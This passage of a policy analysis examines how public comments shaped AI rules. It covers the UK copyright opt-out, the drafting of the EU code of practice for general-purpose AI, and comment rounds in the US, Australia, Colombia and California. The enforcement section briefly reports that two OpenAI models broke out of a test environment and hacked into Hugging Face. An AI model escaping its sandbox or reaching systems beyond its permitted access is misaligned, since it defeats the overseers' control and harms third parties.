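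The consultation still seems to have made a difference of its own. The campaign showed ministers that option 3 would be unpopular with artists, but the consultation responses showed that many of the companies it was meant to help did not want it either. The responses also gave critics an official figure to cite. Baroness Keeley, who chaired the January hearing, began by citing the overwhelming majority and asking ministers to rule out a broad exception. Without the consultation, ministers might have delayed or altered the opt-out, but they would have found it easier to keep it as their preference.

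Some smaller changes are easier to trace to respondents. Several of them proposed a narrower exception for scientific research, and officials added it to the ideas they would explore. Ministers also proposed to end Britain's unusual copyright protection for works that a computer generates without a human author. Most people who answered the question about this protection wanted it removed, and the government had found no evidence that it was still useful.

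### Nothing in its place

On 18 March 2026 Kendall announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", in a statement published as the UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). That left existing law in force, which was in effect option 0. Ministers had written of that option in 2024, "This status quo cannot continue", and no more than a tenth of respondents had chosen it.

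Creators would score zero on the measure of success that Dür and colleagues used for EU lobbying, because the law stayed the same. But they had blocked a change that many of them considered a threat to their livelihoods.

Campaigners made much less progress on what they wanted the government to do. In January Nandy said that ministers had committed to legislating on transparency. In March ministers proposed to develop best practice with industry, which might inform a later law. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training material and collected more than 10,000 signatures, enough to require a government reply. The government answered in August that it was still considering whether it had a role. John McDonnell, an MP who works with the journalists' union, had told a meeting in June that campaigners were "not getting very far in terms of firm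 legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *‘No means no’* (2026).

Kendall had also promised a summer consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or likeness) and an autumn interim report from a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. On 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask when the consultation would begin and whether the taskforce was making progress (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She also asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, because the summer's reorganisation of departments had left this unclear.

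The opt-out could return. Australia ruled out an exception in October 2025 but was considering a leaked opt-out plan a year later, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported. British courts may also change the legal position. In 2025 the High Court rejected Getty Images' claim that importing a model trained abroad infringed copyright, because there was no evidence that the model contained copies of the works. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

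### Did an organised sector outweigh everyone else?

Developers can object that the consultation favoured people who were already organised. Creators have unions, trade associations and famous supporters, and individual creators stood to lose something definite. The gains from cheaper or better AI would be spread across millions of users and companies that do not exist yet. The government's own warning about under-represented users supports part of this objection. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology firms, argued that developers would still train on British works abroad and Britain would miss the economic benefit.

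But the AI developers were also a concentrated interest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all responded, and large companies have other ways to get a minister's attention. At the January hearing, Lord McNally said that one company had just mentioned its plan to invest £5 billion in Britain, and that this "always carries weight". Not all the creators were powerful, either. In ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), Dinenage said that the concerns her committee heard went well beyond star names. Creators were also defending an existing legal right, and the number of people who would benefit from overriding it does not settle whether the government should.

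The objection is strongest against treating the 88 percent as a mandate for option 1, which ministers did not do. They dropped option 3 without adopting option 1, and commissioned research on how copyright affects businesses that use AI.

People with a stake in frontier safety are harder to organise than creators. A novelist can find out that a company has copied her books, and professional bodies will complain on her behalf. Nobody knows in advance who will suffer if a frontier model helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Charities and researchers speak up about such risks, but they don't represent members who are already losing income.

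Creators also had the advantage of wanting to stop a change. Copyright law already favoured them, so they won when ministers did nothing. Despite being well organised, they could not get ministers to pass a disclosure law. People who want safety rules for frontier models also need ministers to act, and each delay leaves companies free to carry on as they are. The same December 2024 consultation paper repeated Labour's promise to legislate on the most powerful models. Nearly two years later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

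## Who shaped the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI?

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025, while about 1,000 people from companies, charities, universities and public bodies commented on their drafts. No other rules for frontier AI have involved so many outsiders in the drafting. The experts published three drafts before the final text, so we can see what changed and, in a few cases, who asked for the change.

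### Why signatures mattered

The AI Act only briefly describes the duties of providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. All providers must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls "systemic risk", must also test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyber attacks.

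Article 56 leaves the practical detail to a code of practice. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that under this article the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, may encourage interested groups to help draft the code and may invite providers to sign it. Civil society therefore had no right to take part in the drafting, and companies did not have to sign the code.

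The AI Act's duties bind every provider, whether or not it signs the code. A signatory can show that it complies by following the code, and the European Commission promised to focus its checks on whether signatories do so. A company that doesn't sign must prove that its own methods meet the Act's requirements. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

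Signing was therefore useful to companies, but the Commission also needed them to sign. If most large developers had refused, the code would have looked like a failure, and the AI Office would have had to judge each company's alternative methods separately. Companies could use this to bargain over the text. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate lobbying. A civil society representative told the two groups that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so the drafters would concede enough to get them to sign.

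Instead of relying on companies to sign, the Commission can give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of national experts can block by a qualified majority. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, who works at the think tank The Future Society, urged the Commission to make full use of its bargaining power, since it could adopt the code, or even a stricter one, without any signatures. They pointed out that Meta had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

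That would have been politically difficult. The Commission had begun to simplify its digital rules, and the US government's mission to the EU had sent it a letter opposing the code (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The Commission also could not fine anyone yet, because its powers to enforce these duties would not start until August 2026.

### How the drafting worked

1. **30 July 2024.** The AI Office opened a public consultation and invited people to apply to take part in the drafting. The consultation lasted seven weeks, but applications for the drafting closed on 25 August, according to the questionnaire that COMMUNIA, an association that promotes the public domain, reproduced with its response. The consultation drew about 430 responses.
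2. **30 September.** Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary online. The AI Office had chosen 13 chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had put themselves forward, among them Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and companies' internal governance.
3. **23 October.** The chairs held the first workshop for model providers only, three weeks before anyone saw a draft.
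4. **14 November.** The Commission published the first draft. Participants had two weeks to comment in writing and sent 354 submissions.
5. **19 December.** The second draft appeared, with comments due by 15 January.
6. **11 March 2025.** The third draft came out about three weeks late. Participants had until 30 March to respond.
7. **10 July.** The Commission published the final code, more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May.

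The chairs left much undecided at the start. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contains dozens of questions for participants, such as what counts as a serious incident and when outside testing might be counterproductive. This suggests more room for input than in the UK's copyright paper, where many of the questions were about how to implement an option ministers already preferred. But the chairs also said the AI Act was their main guide, so participants could influence how companies would carry out their duties under the Act but not add new ones.

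Published participant counts differ. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives nearly 1,000 for the opening plenary, and its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives "over 1,000" for the whole process. The AI Office's farewell message to participants, which appears in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, gives a total of more than 1,400, with over 1,600 written responses to the three drafts. The larger figure probably includes people who joined after the opening, although Marcelin and Apraxine attribute nearly 1,400 to the first round alone. The number of organisations was much smaller, at nearly 400 according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

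### Who could speak to the chairs

Providers sat in the working groups with the other participants and also met the chairs in workshops of their own during each drafting round. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the invited firms, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Other participants had far less contact. In the large online meetings, they submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or type comments. Some had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

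In December 2024 the European Commission promised to share the minutes of the provider workshops with all participants (*Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2024), but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said this never happened. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

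Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which providers had dedicated workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but the chairs decided the code's wording, and no participant had a vote on it.

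There is a reasonable case for giving providers extra time. As the Commission pointed out, they are the ones who must follow the code. They also know things that outsiders do not, such as how long a thorough test takes or which security measures would slow down research. Without that knowledge, drafters could write rules that engineers can't carry out and that therefore protect nobody. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

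This justifies holding the workshops, but not withholding the minutes from everyone else. With the minutes, an independent researcher could have challenged a company's claim that a test was impossible. This also doesn't explain why civil society had to wait until the last round, since the chairs could have met each group separately from the start.

### The consultants

The AI Office hired a consortium to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Corporate Europe Observatory found that all three had links to companies the code would cover. Wavestone had been helping French firms adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which sells the services of several model providers, bought Intellera in April 2024. Google, Microsoft,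 Meta, Apple and Amazon's cloud business were all paying members of CEPS.

In May 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they accused Wavestone and Intellera of having a direct commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's tender had excluded bidders whose conflicting interests might harm their work.

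The links are well documented, but there is no evidence that the consultants used them. Insiders said the consortium organised meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising matters most here, because someone who condenses hundreds of submissions can play down an argument without anyone noticing, though nobody has produced a summary in which this happened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, but he considered them politically problematic.

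### What changed between the drafts

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every provider of the most advanced models must assess | Six: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Four: discrimination and automated AI research are no longer on the list |
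| Outside evaluation | "Sufficient independent expert testing" before release | Providers must allow external evaluators |
| Copyright complaints | Providers "encouraged" to name a contact and accept complaints | Providers must do both |
| Infringing uses of a model | Providers "encouraged" to make business customers promise to prevent repeated copying | Providers must prohibit infringing uses in their terms and build in technical safeguards |

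The best evidence of company influence is a change to the code's list of systemic risks. The second draft divided risks into those that providers had to assess and a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then argued, in confidential papers to EU governments, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the weaker category. The chairs moved it there in the third draft. The two companies used identical wording, so they probably coordinated or copied from a common source.

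The request came before the change, but nobody has shown how it reached the chairs from national governments, or that it persuaded them. The chairs also had a legal reason to make the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and discrimination isn't specific to those capabilities, since a small, simple recruitment tool can also discriminate on a large scale. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, which supports keeping discrimination on the list.

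Seven MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act protested that it was "suddenly entirely voluntary" for companies to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy, according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final code did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that companies must assess. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights group WITNESS nevertheless said that the final text defined systemic risk more clearly and broadly than the third draft, and welcomed its coverage of threats to democracy and human rights. Providers must therefore look beyond the four listed risks, but they have more discretion to conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk.

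**Outside evaluation.** The first draft would have had independent experts test the most advanced models before release. WITNESS and other groups complained that the third draft had moved away from this as the default. Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the final code requires providers to allow external evaluators before and after release, and calls this provision controversial. WITNESS welcomed outside audits in one passage and regretted the lack of a stronger requirement in another, which suggests that the chairs restored the principle but left companies some discretion. Companies also set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, so an evaluator may find a model dangerous but be unable to say that it breaks the code.

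A representative of a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would make them prove their own compliance. The third draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of datasets bought from others with a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on infringing uses of a model with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

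Copyright owners then regained some of what they had lost. The final code requires providers to ban infringing uses in their terms, respect paywalls, handle complaints and keep their crawlers away from pirate sites on an official list. CCIA Europe, the technology trade association, complained that the rules on complaints and opt-outs had become worse, which suggests the owners had gained something. But the owners did not get a title-by-title list of the works used in training, which the European Writers' Council considered essential, and Gil Gasiola's summary of the copyright chapter includes no duty to check purchased datasets.

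The first draft of the code promised "appropriate" protection for whistleblowers, but its only specific measure was that companies would tell staff about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, "provided such a mailbox is operational". The chairs asked participants what else to include. The lobbying papers the campaigners published contain much less about whistleblowing than about copyright and discrimination, perhaps because EU law already protected whistleblowers and the code would add little.

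The campaigners' investigation is limited because it relied partly on anonymous interviews with people who were unhappy with the process and came out while the chairs were still working on the final text. Several provisions became stronger again in that text, so the conclusion that companies weakened the code fits the third draft better than the final one.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributes the changes to feedback on the second draft but does not say whose feedback led to which change. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they had refined the measures "while maintaining the Code's Objectives". When a researcher asked for the submissions, participant lists and workshop minutes in December 2025, the Commission asked them to narrow the request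 to 15 documents. If the chairs had explained in each round why they accepted or rejected the main requests, outsiders could have checked the campaigners' claims against those explanations.

### The last weeks

The final round of comments closed at the end of March 2025, and the chairs then spent more than three months finishing the text in private. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in June that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission during this period and exclusive access to the latest version.

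After publication, five MEPs made a similar complaint in a letter quoted in Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the rules on assessing and reducing risks. Most providers had reportedly received the full text of the final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on these changes. The first draft would have had companies publish their safety frameworks and their reports on each model, with redactions for security and trade secrets.

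If the letter is right, the most important access came after the open process had ended, and the 18 working group meetings and plenaries give a misleading picture of how people influenced the final text. Wagner and colleagues found something similar in US air pollution rules, but there companies had most of their contact with officials before the public could comment.

Yet one of the letter's signatories, the Italian MEP Brando Benifei, was fairly satisfied with the outcome. He said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that providers had no excuse for ignoring the code because they had "obtained important concessions". He and Michael McNamara, co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the AI Act, called the result a "compromise that retains core protections" in a statement summarised in MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's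 code of practice* (2025). CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they acknowledged heavy lobbying but thought the drafters had balanced the demands of industry and civil society.

Politicians who want companies to sign a code have a reason to praise it, so their praise is weak evidence that the balance was right. Still, both industry and civil society could point to provisions they disliked and others they had won. Later research also suggests that the code has some substance. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the AI Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the code requires extensive measures against it. They also warn that industry's role in writing such rules and providers' discretion in applying them could weaken the limits on AI agents.

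Some groups left before the process ended, including Reporters Without Borders, which had warned about deepfakes and propaganda. A representative of another organisation, who stayed, told Corporate Europe Observatory that remaining let the Commission "rubber stamp" the process, but that the minimum standards might fall further if they left. A group in that position has much less bargaining power than a company that can refuse to sign the code.

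### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code as adequate on 1 August 2025. Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. Anthropic also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign.

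The Commission had made signing more attractive. Gil Gasiola notes that during the first year, if signatories had not yet fully carried out their commitments, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of breaking the Act.

The European Commission later listed 28 full signatories, but its more recent list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, has 21, plus xAI. One name is new and eight are gone, all of them little-known organisations such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, so the change hardly affects the code's coverage of frontier AI. The absence of some large companies matters more. Apple was invited to the provider workshops but is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

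Most leading Western developers signed the code after these concessions, but Meta still refused. We can't tell how many would have signed a stricter code, since the signatories had good reason to sign anyway. Otherwise, they would have had to justify their own methods to the regulator.

### Energy use and the power to correct the code

In 2026 a dispute over energy reporting raised the question of who is responsible for the code's wording. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. An MEP complained that the code appeared to exempt providers from this requirement in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend parts of it.

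The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry and described it in *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She asked the Commission to answer the point about energy, and to explain why it could not assess individual elements of the code and how it would decide whether to give the code general validity. She requested a first meeting by 20 March.

If the Commission is right about its powers, the arrangement has a serious gap in accountability, because the independent experts who wrote the code do not answer to voters and the Commission, which answers to Parliament, cannot correct a mistake in an individual clause. The Commission's position is also hard to reconcile with the MEPs' complaint that it had allowed late removals from the text.

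### What has happened since

The Commission has not used an implementing act to make the code generally valid, and the July 2025 text remains in place. Signatories now meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office to discuss how to apply it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had joined the taskforce, which first met at the end of January, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (2026). At its fourth meeting, on 17 July, the group discussed how to monitor models after release and how crawlers should respect copyright owners' opt-outs, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

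Charities, authors and researchers could comment on all three drafts, but the taskforce is made up of signatories. The code repeatedly uses terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonable", so whoever decides what they mean can affect companies' duties as much as the drafters did. WITNESS had asked the Commission to work with civil society and academics when it updates the code.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, and asked those with the most advanced models additional questions about their safety duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*,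 Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes this as the end of a very cooperative period.

Enforcement also gives outsiders a new way to be heard. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), any person or organisation can now report a suspected breach to the AI Office. Companies that build on someone else's model have a separate complaints channel, and whistleblowers have a confidential mailbox, which the code's first draft could mention only as a possibility. A charity whose comment on the third draft had no visible effect may find a well-documented report more useful, because it concerns a duty the company already has.

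The AI Office may struggle to keep up. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, although signatories such as OpenAI have committed to reporting serious incidents. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

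## What did the US, Australia, Colombia and California do with comments on AI?

Most governments leave less of a record of their consultations than the EU did with its three drafts. Aaronson and Moreno asked five questions about each of three calls for comment on AI: how and when the government sought comments, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to reach a broad cross-section of people, who responded, and whether it gave evidence that it used the responses.

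| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Open-weight models | Safe and responsible AI | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI |
| Comment period | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510, of which 447 are public | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Individuals, 36% of the public responses | Academics, 58% |
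| Business share | 12% | 30% of the public responses | 25% |
| Result | Report to the president, July 2024 | Interim response, 17 January 2024 | Final roadmap, 12 February 2024 |

Aaronson and Moreno added two levels, "acknowledge" and "responsive", to the IAP2 spectrum. They concluded that all three governments acknowledged the comments but none was responsive, because none "really took the comments they received and changed policies".

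They also objected that less than one percent of each population took part. This objection is weak because hardly any written consultation reaches one percent of a country, and one good comment can be enough to change a rule. Their finding about responsiveness matters more, and the evidence for it differs a lot between the three countries.

### Colombia's six days

Colombia best fits Aaronson and Moreno's conclusion. The science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the call for comments. It first posted the call on social media on 1 February, five days before the deadline, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The final roadmap appeared six days after the consultation closed. In it, the ministry wrote that comments had improved the text, but Aaronson and Moreno found the draft's structure and content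 intact, with no changes marked.

When Moreno asked what had happened to the comments, the ministry replied by email that its technical team had analysed them carefully and incorporated the relevant ones. It said the consultation was meant to "validate and enrich" the roadmap's objectives and priorities, among other things.

The ministry's claim could be true, since six days is long enough to read 73 responses and reword some paragraphs. But it is very little time to rethink a national strategy, particularly one that officials had already discussed with academics and industry leaders. The ministry could have proved its claim by naming one change, but it didn't name any. Comparing the two texts line by line would show how much the wording changed, but not which comments led to the changes.

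### Did the US agency ignore its comments?

The evidence that the United States ignored comments is weaker. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, asked whether the government should restrict open-weight models. NTIA counted 332 comments, and Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, counted 326 after removing duplicates. She complained that the agency's final report "barely referred" to them.

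In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA wrote that its findings were "based in large part on this feedback". The report's endnotes quote comments from more than two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Mozilla, the research institute RAND and Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse. OpenAI, for example, described how it disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running those models on their own computers.

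NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for now and prepare to restrict them if the evidence of danger grew. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had proposed something very similar in its comment: it did not want export controls on these models yet, but wanted the government to have such policies ready. The match doesn't show that the comment caused the recommendation. In December 2023, two months before the call for comments opened, Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, had said that the review would seek to "maximize the value of open source AI tools while minimizing the harms", so a cautious middle position was likely from the start.

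There is better evidence that the consultation influenced the agency's method. On 21 March 2024, with the comment period still open, Davidson said the agency had "already learned" the importance of marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what closed models and existing information already make possible. The final report used marginal risk as its basic test. But NTIA also relied heavily on an academic paper by Kapoor and colleagues that took the same approach, so the agency might have picked up the idea without the consultation.

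A narrower version of Aaronson's criticism holds. NTIA did not report how many respondents held each view or explain why it turned down particular requests. Individuals sent three-quarters of the comments, but those NTIA quoted came mainly from organisations. Readers can see which comments the agency found useful but not what it rejected. When Aaronson tried to ask the staff about this, they agreed to talk on 4 October 2024 and then cancelled.

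The respondents were also a poor guide to public opinion. Most of them supported open models, though often while acknowledging the risks. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people that Aaronson cites, 23 percent supported "open sourcing powerful AI models", 47 percent opposed it and 30 percent did not know.

The report had little time to take effect. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which NTIA had written it.

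### Australia's expert group and its guardrails

Of the three, Australia gave the fullest account of what it did with the comments. In its interim response, the government summarised the submissions and its plans, and answered suggestions from particular respondents, including the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Many respondents had urged specialist oversight, so the government set up a temporary expert group to help design "guardrails" for AI. It also promised to explore a permanent advisory body.

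Aaronson and Moreno describe all this, yet they give Australia the same rating as Colombia. Their scale has no level for a government that explains itself and makes a modest change. Australia's expert group was a change in procedure, and officials might have created one anyway. But unlike the Colombian ministry, the Australian government publicly linked the group to the submissions, and others could check that claim.

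The expert group worked until the end of September 2024. That month Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, human oversight and record-keeping. At that point the 2023 consultation looked like a success for respondents who wanted regulation.

Fifteen months later the government dropped the idea. Its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 relies instead on existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and employment. The law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* confirms that the government will not impose the proposed guardrails or pass a separate AI Act. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, describes a pause that gave business what it wanted, but adds that the government partly met unions' demand that workers be central to the plan.

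According to MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025), ministers also committed A$29.9 million to an AI Safety Institute. *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the institute will monitor and test AI systems and share information about their risks.

In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) call the decision "a major reversal", though they accept that avoiding big legal changes suits the plan's main goal. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, presented the decision as pragmatic realism. The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* counters that relying on old laws is a "structural gamble" because some risks involve privacy, competition, employment and national security at once.

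The 2023 comments seem to have helped start the work on guardrails, even though the same Labor government, with a different industry minister, later stopped it. The comments would have looked much more influential in September 2024 than in December 2025.

### The US AI Action Plan

The largest American comment round on AI began on 6 February 2025, two weeks after Trump ordered officials to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a request for information and accepted responses until 15 March. NITRD (2025), the federal office that helped run the round, published 10,068 responses. The White House (2025) took the volume as a sign of Americans' "deep interest" in the future of AI.

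The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) sorted the responses. In IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals account for 9,313 of them, or 93 percent. About 95 percent of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, many of them worried about artists, and most of their comments were very short and hostile to AI. IFP also identified 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 of these, evidence of risks for 605 and export controls for 194. (A recommendation could fall under several topics.)

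Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, divided the responses differently, into 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from smaller technology firms and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". They used "civil society" far more broadly than usual, to include private individuals, trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. They discarded the other 485 responses as off-topic, unserious or too vague.

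The White House released the plan on 23 July. The most systematic comparison with the comments is IAPP's *AI in every home*, which set 755 submissions from organisations against the final text:

- **In both.** Many organisations wanted investment in AI education and training, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government, companies and universities. The plan promises all of these.
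- **Mainly in the plan.** Only a few organisations gave priority to opposing "woke AI", which the plan treats as a major goal. It also goes further than the comments on chip manufacturing, export controls and military use.
- **Mainly in the comments.** Organisations frequently asked for guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. The plan contains no copyright guidance, no proposal for a privacy law and almost nothing on safeguards.

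The comparison is by theme, so it does not show what share of the 4,784 recommendations the White House adopted. It also leaves out most of what individuals wrote, though IAPP notes that nearly all of them raised copyright. Copyright drew by far the most responses, but officials left it out of the plan. Trump did address it in his speech announcing the plan, arguing that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

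British ministers dropped their copyright plan after similar opposition, but their plan required Parliament to change the law. The White House was not asking Congress for a copyright exception and did not have to reply to anyone, so it could ignore the subject with few consequences.

Companies did much better than individuals, though not in every case. Carvão and colleagues reviewed submissions from the main developers and investors, which readers can compare with IAPP's account of the plan.

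| What companies asked for | What the plan and its executive orders did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta: federal law should override state AI laws | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| Meta: promote open models, and help American ones spread abroad | Backed research on open models and exports of American AI |
| Microsoft and Amazon: more use of AI in defence and intelligence | Made the Defense Department's use of AI a priority |
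| Microsoft and IBM: build on the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk | Kept the framework, but ordered the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change |
| Anthropic: strict export controls, and compulsory tests if models pose critical national security risks | Stressed export controls and supported evaluations, without compulsory tests |

The plan closely matches the companies' submissions on several points, but most of its direction predates the comments. Trump's order of January 2025 already aimed at American "dominance" in AI, and the administration told respondents in its request for information that the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The White House also had its own reasons to limit state laws and had supported an attempt in Congress to suspend them, which failed shortly before the plan came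 out. The companies' submissions may have supplied details and arguments for goals the administration already had.

Better evidence does not seem to explain the companies' success either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and counted the sources they cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law. A small cluster of organisations accounted for over half of all self-citations.

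This weakens the idea that companies dominate AI policy by submitting large amounts of technical information in their comments. But the study measured what commenters supplied, not what officials used. Companies may also offer knowledge without citations, and they can lobby officials outside the comment process.

### California's veto and its experts

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, a bill by San Francisco senator Scott Wiener covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents, and the state could have sued them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous,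 and that it ignored how people used the models.

Newsom then asked three people to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Choosing academics and the head of a think tank was unusual. *Regulating AI* (2026) finds that in most state AI committees, industry seems to have had the most central role, followed by government and academia.

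The group published a draft in March 2025 with a public feedback form and released its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) lists 24 experts who reviewed the draft, nearly all from universities and research institutes. The group also received more than 60 public submissions, with at least a quarter each from academia, business and civil society.

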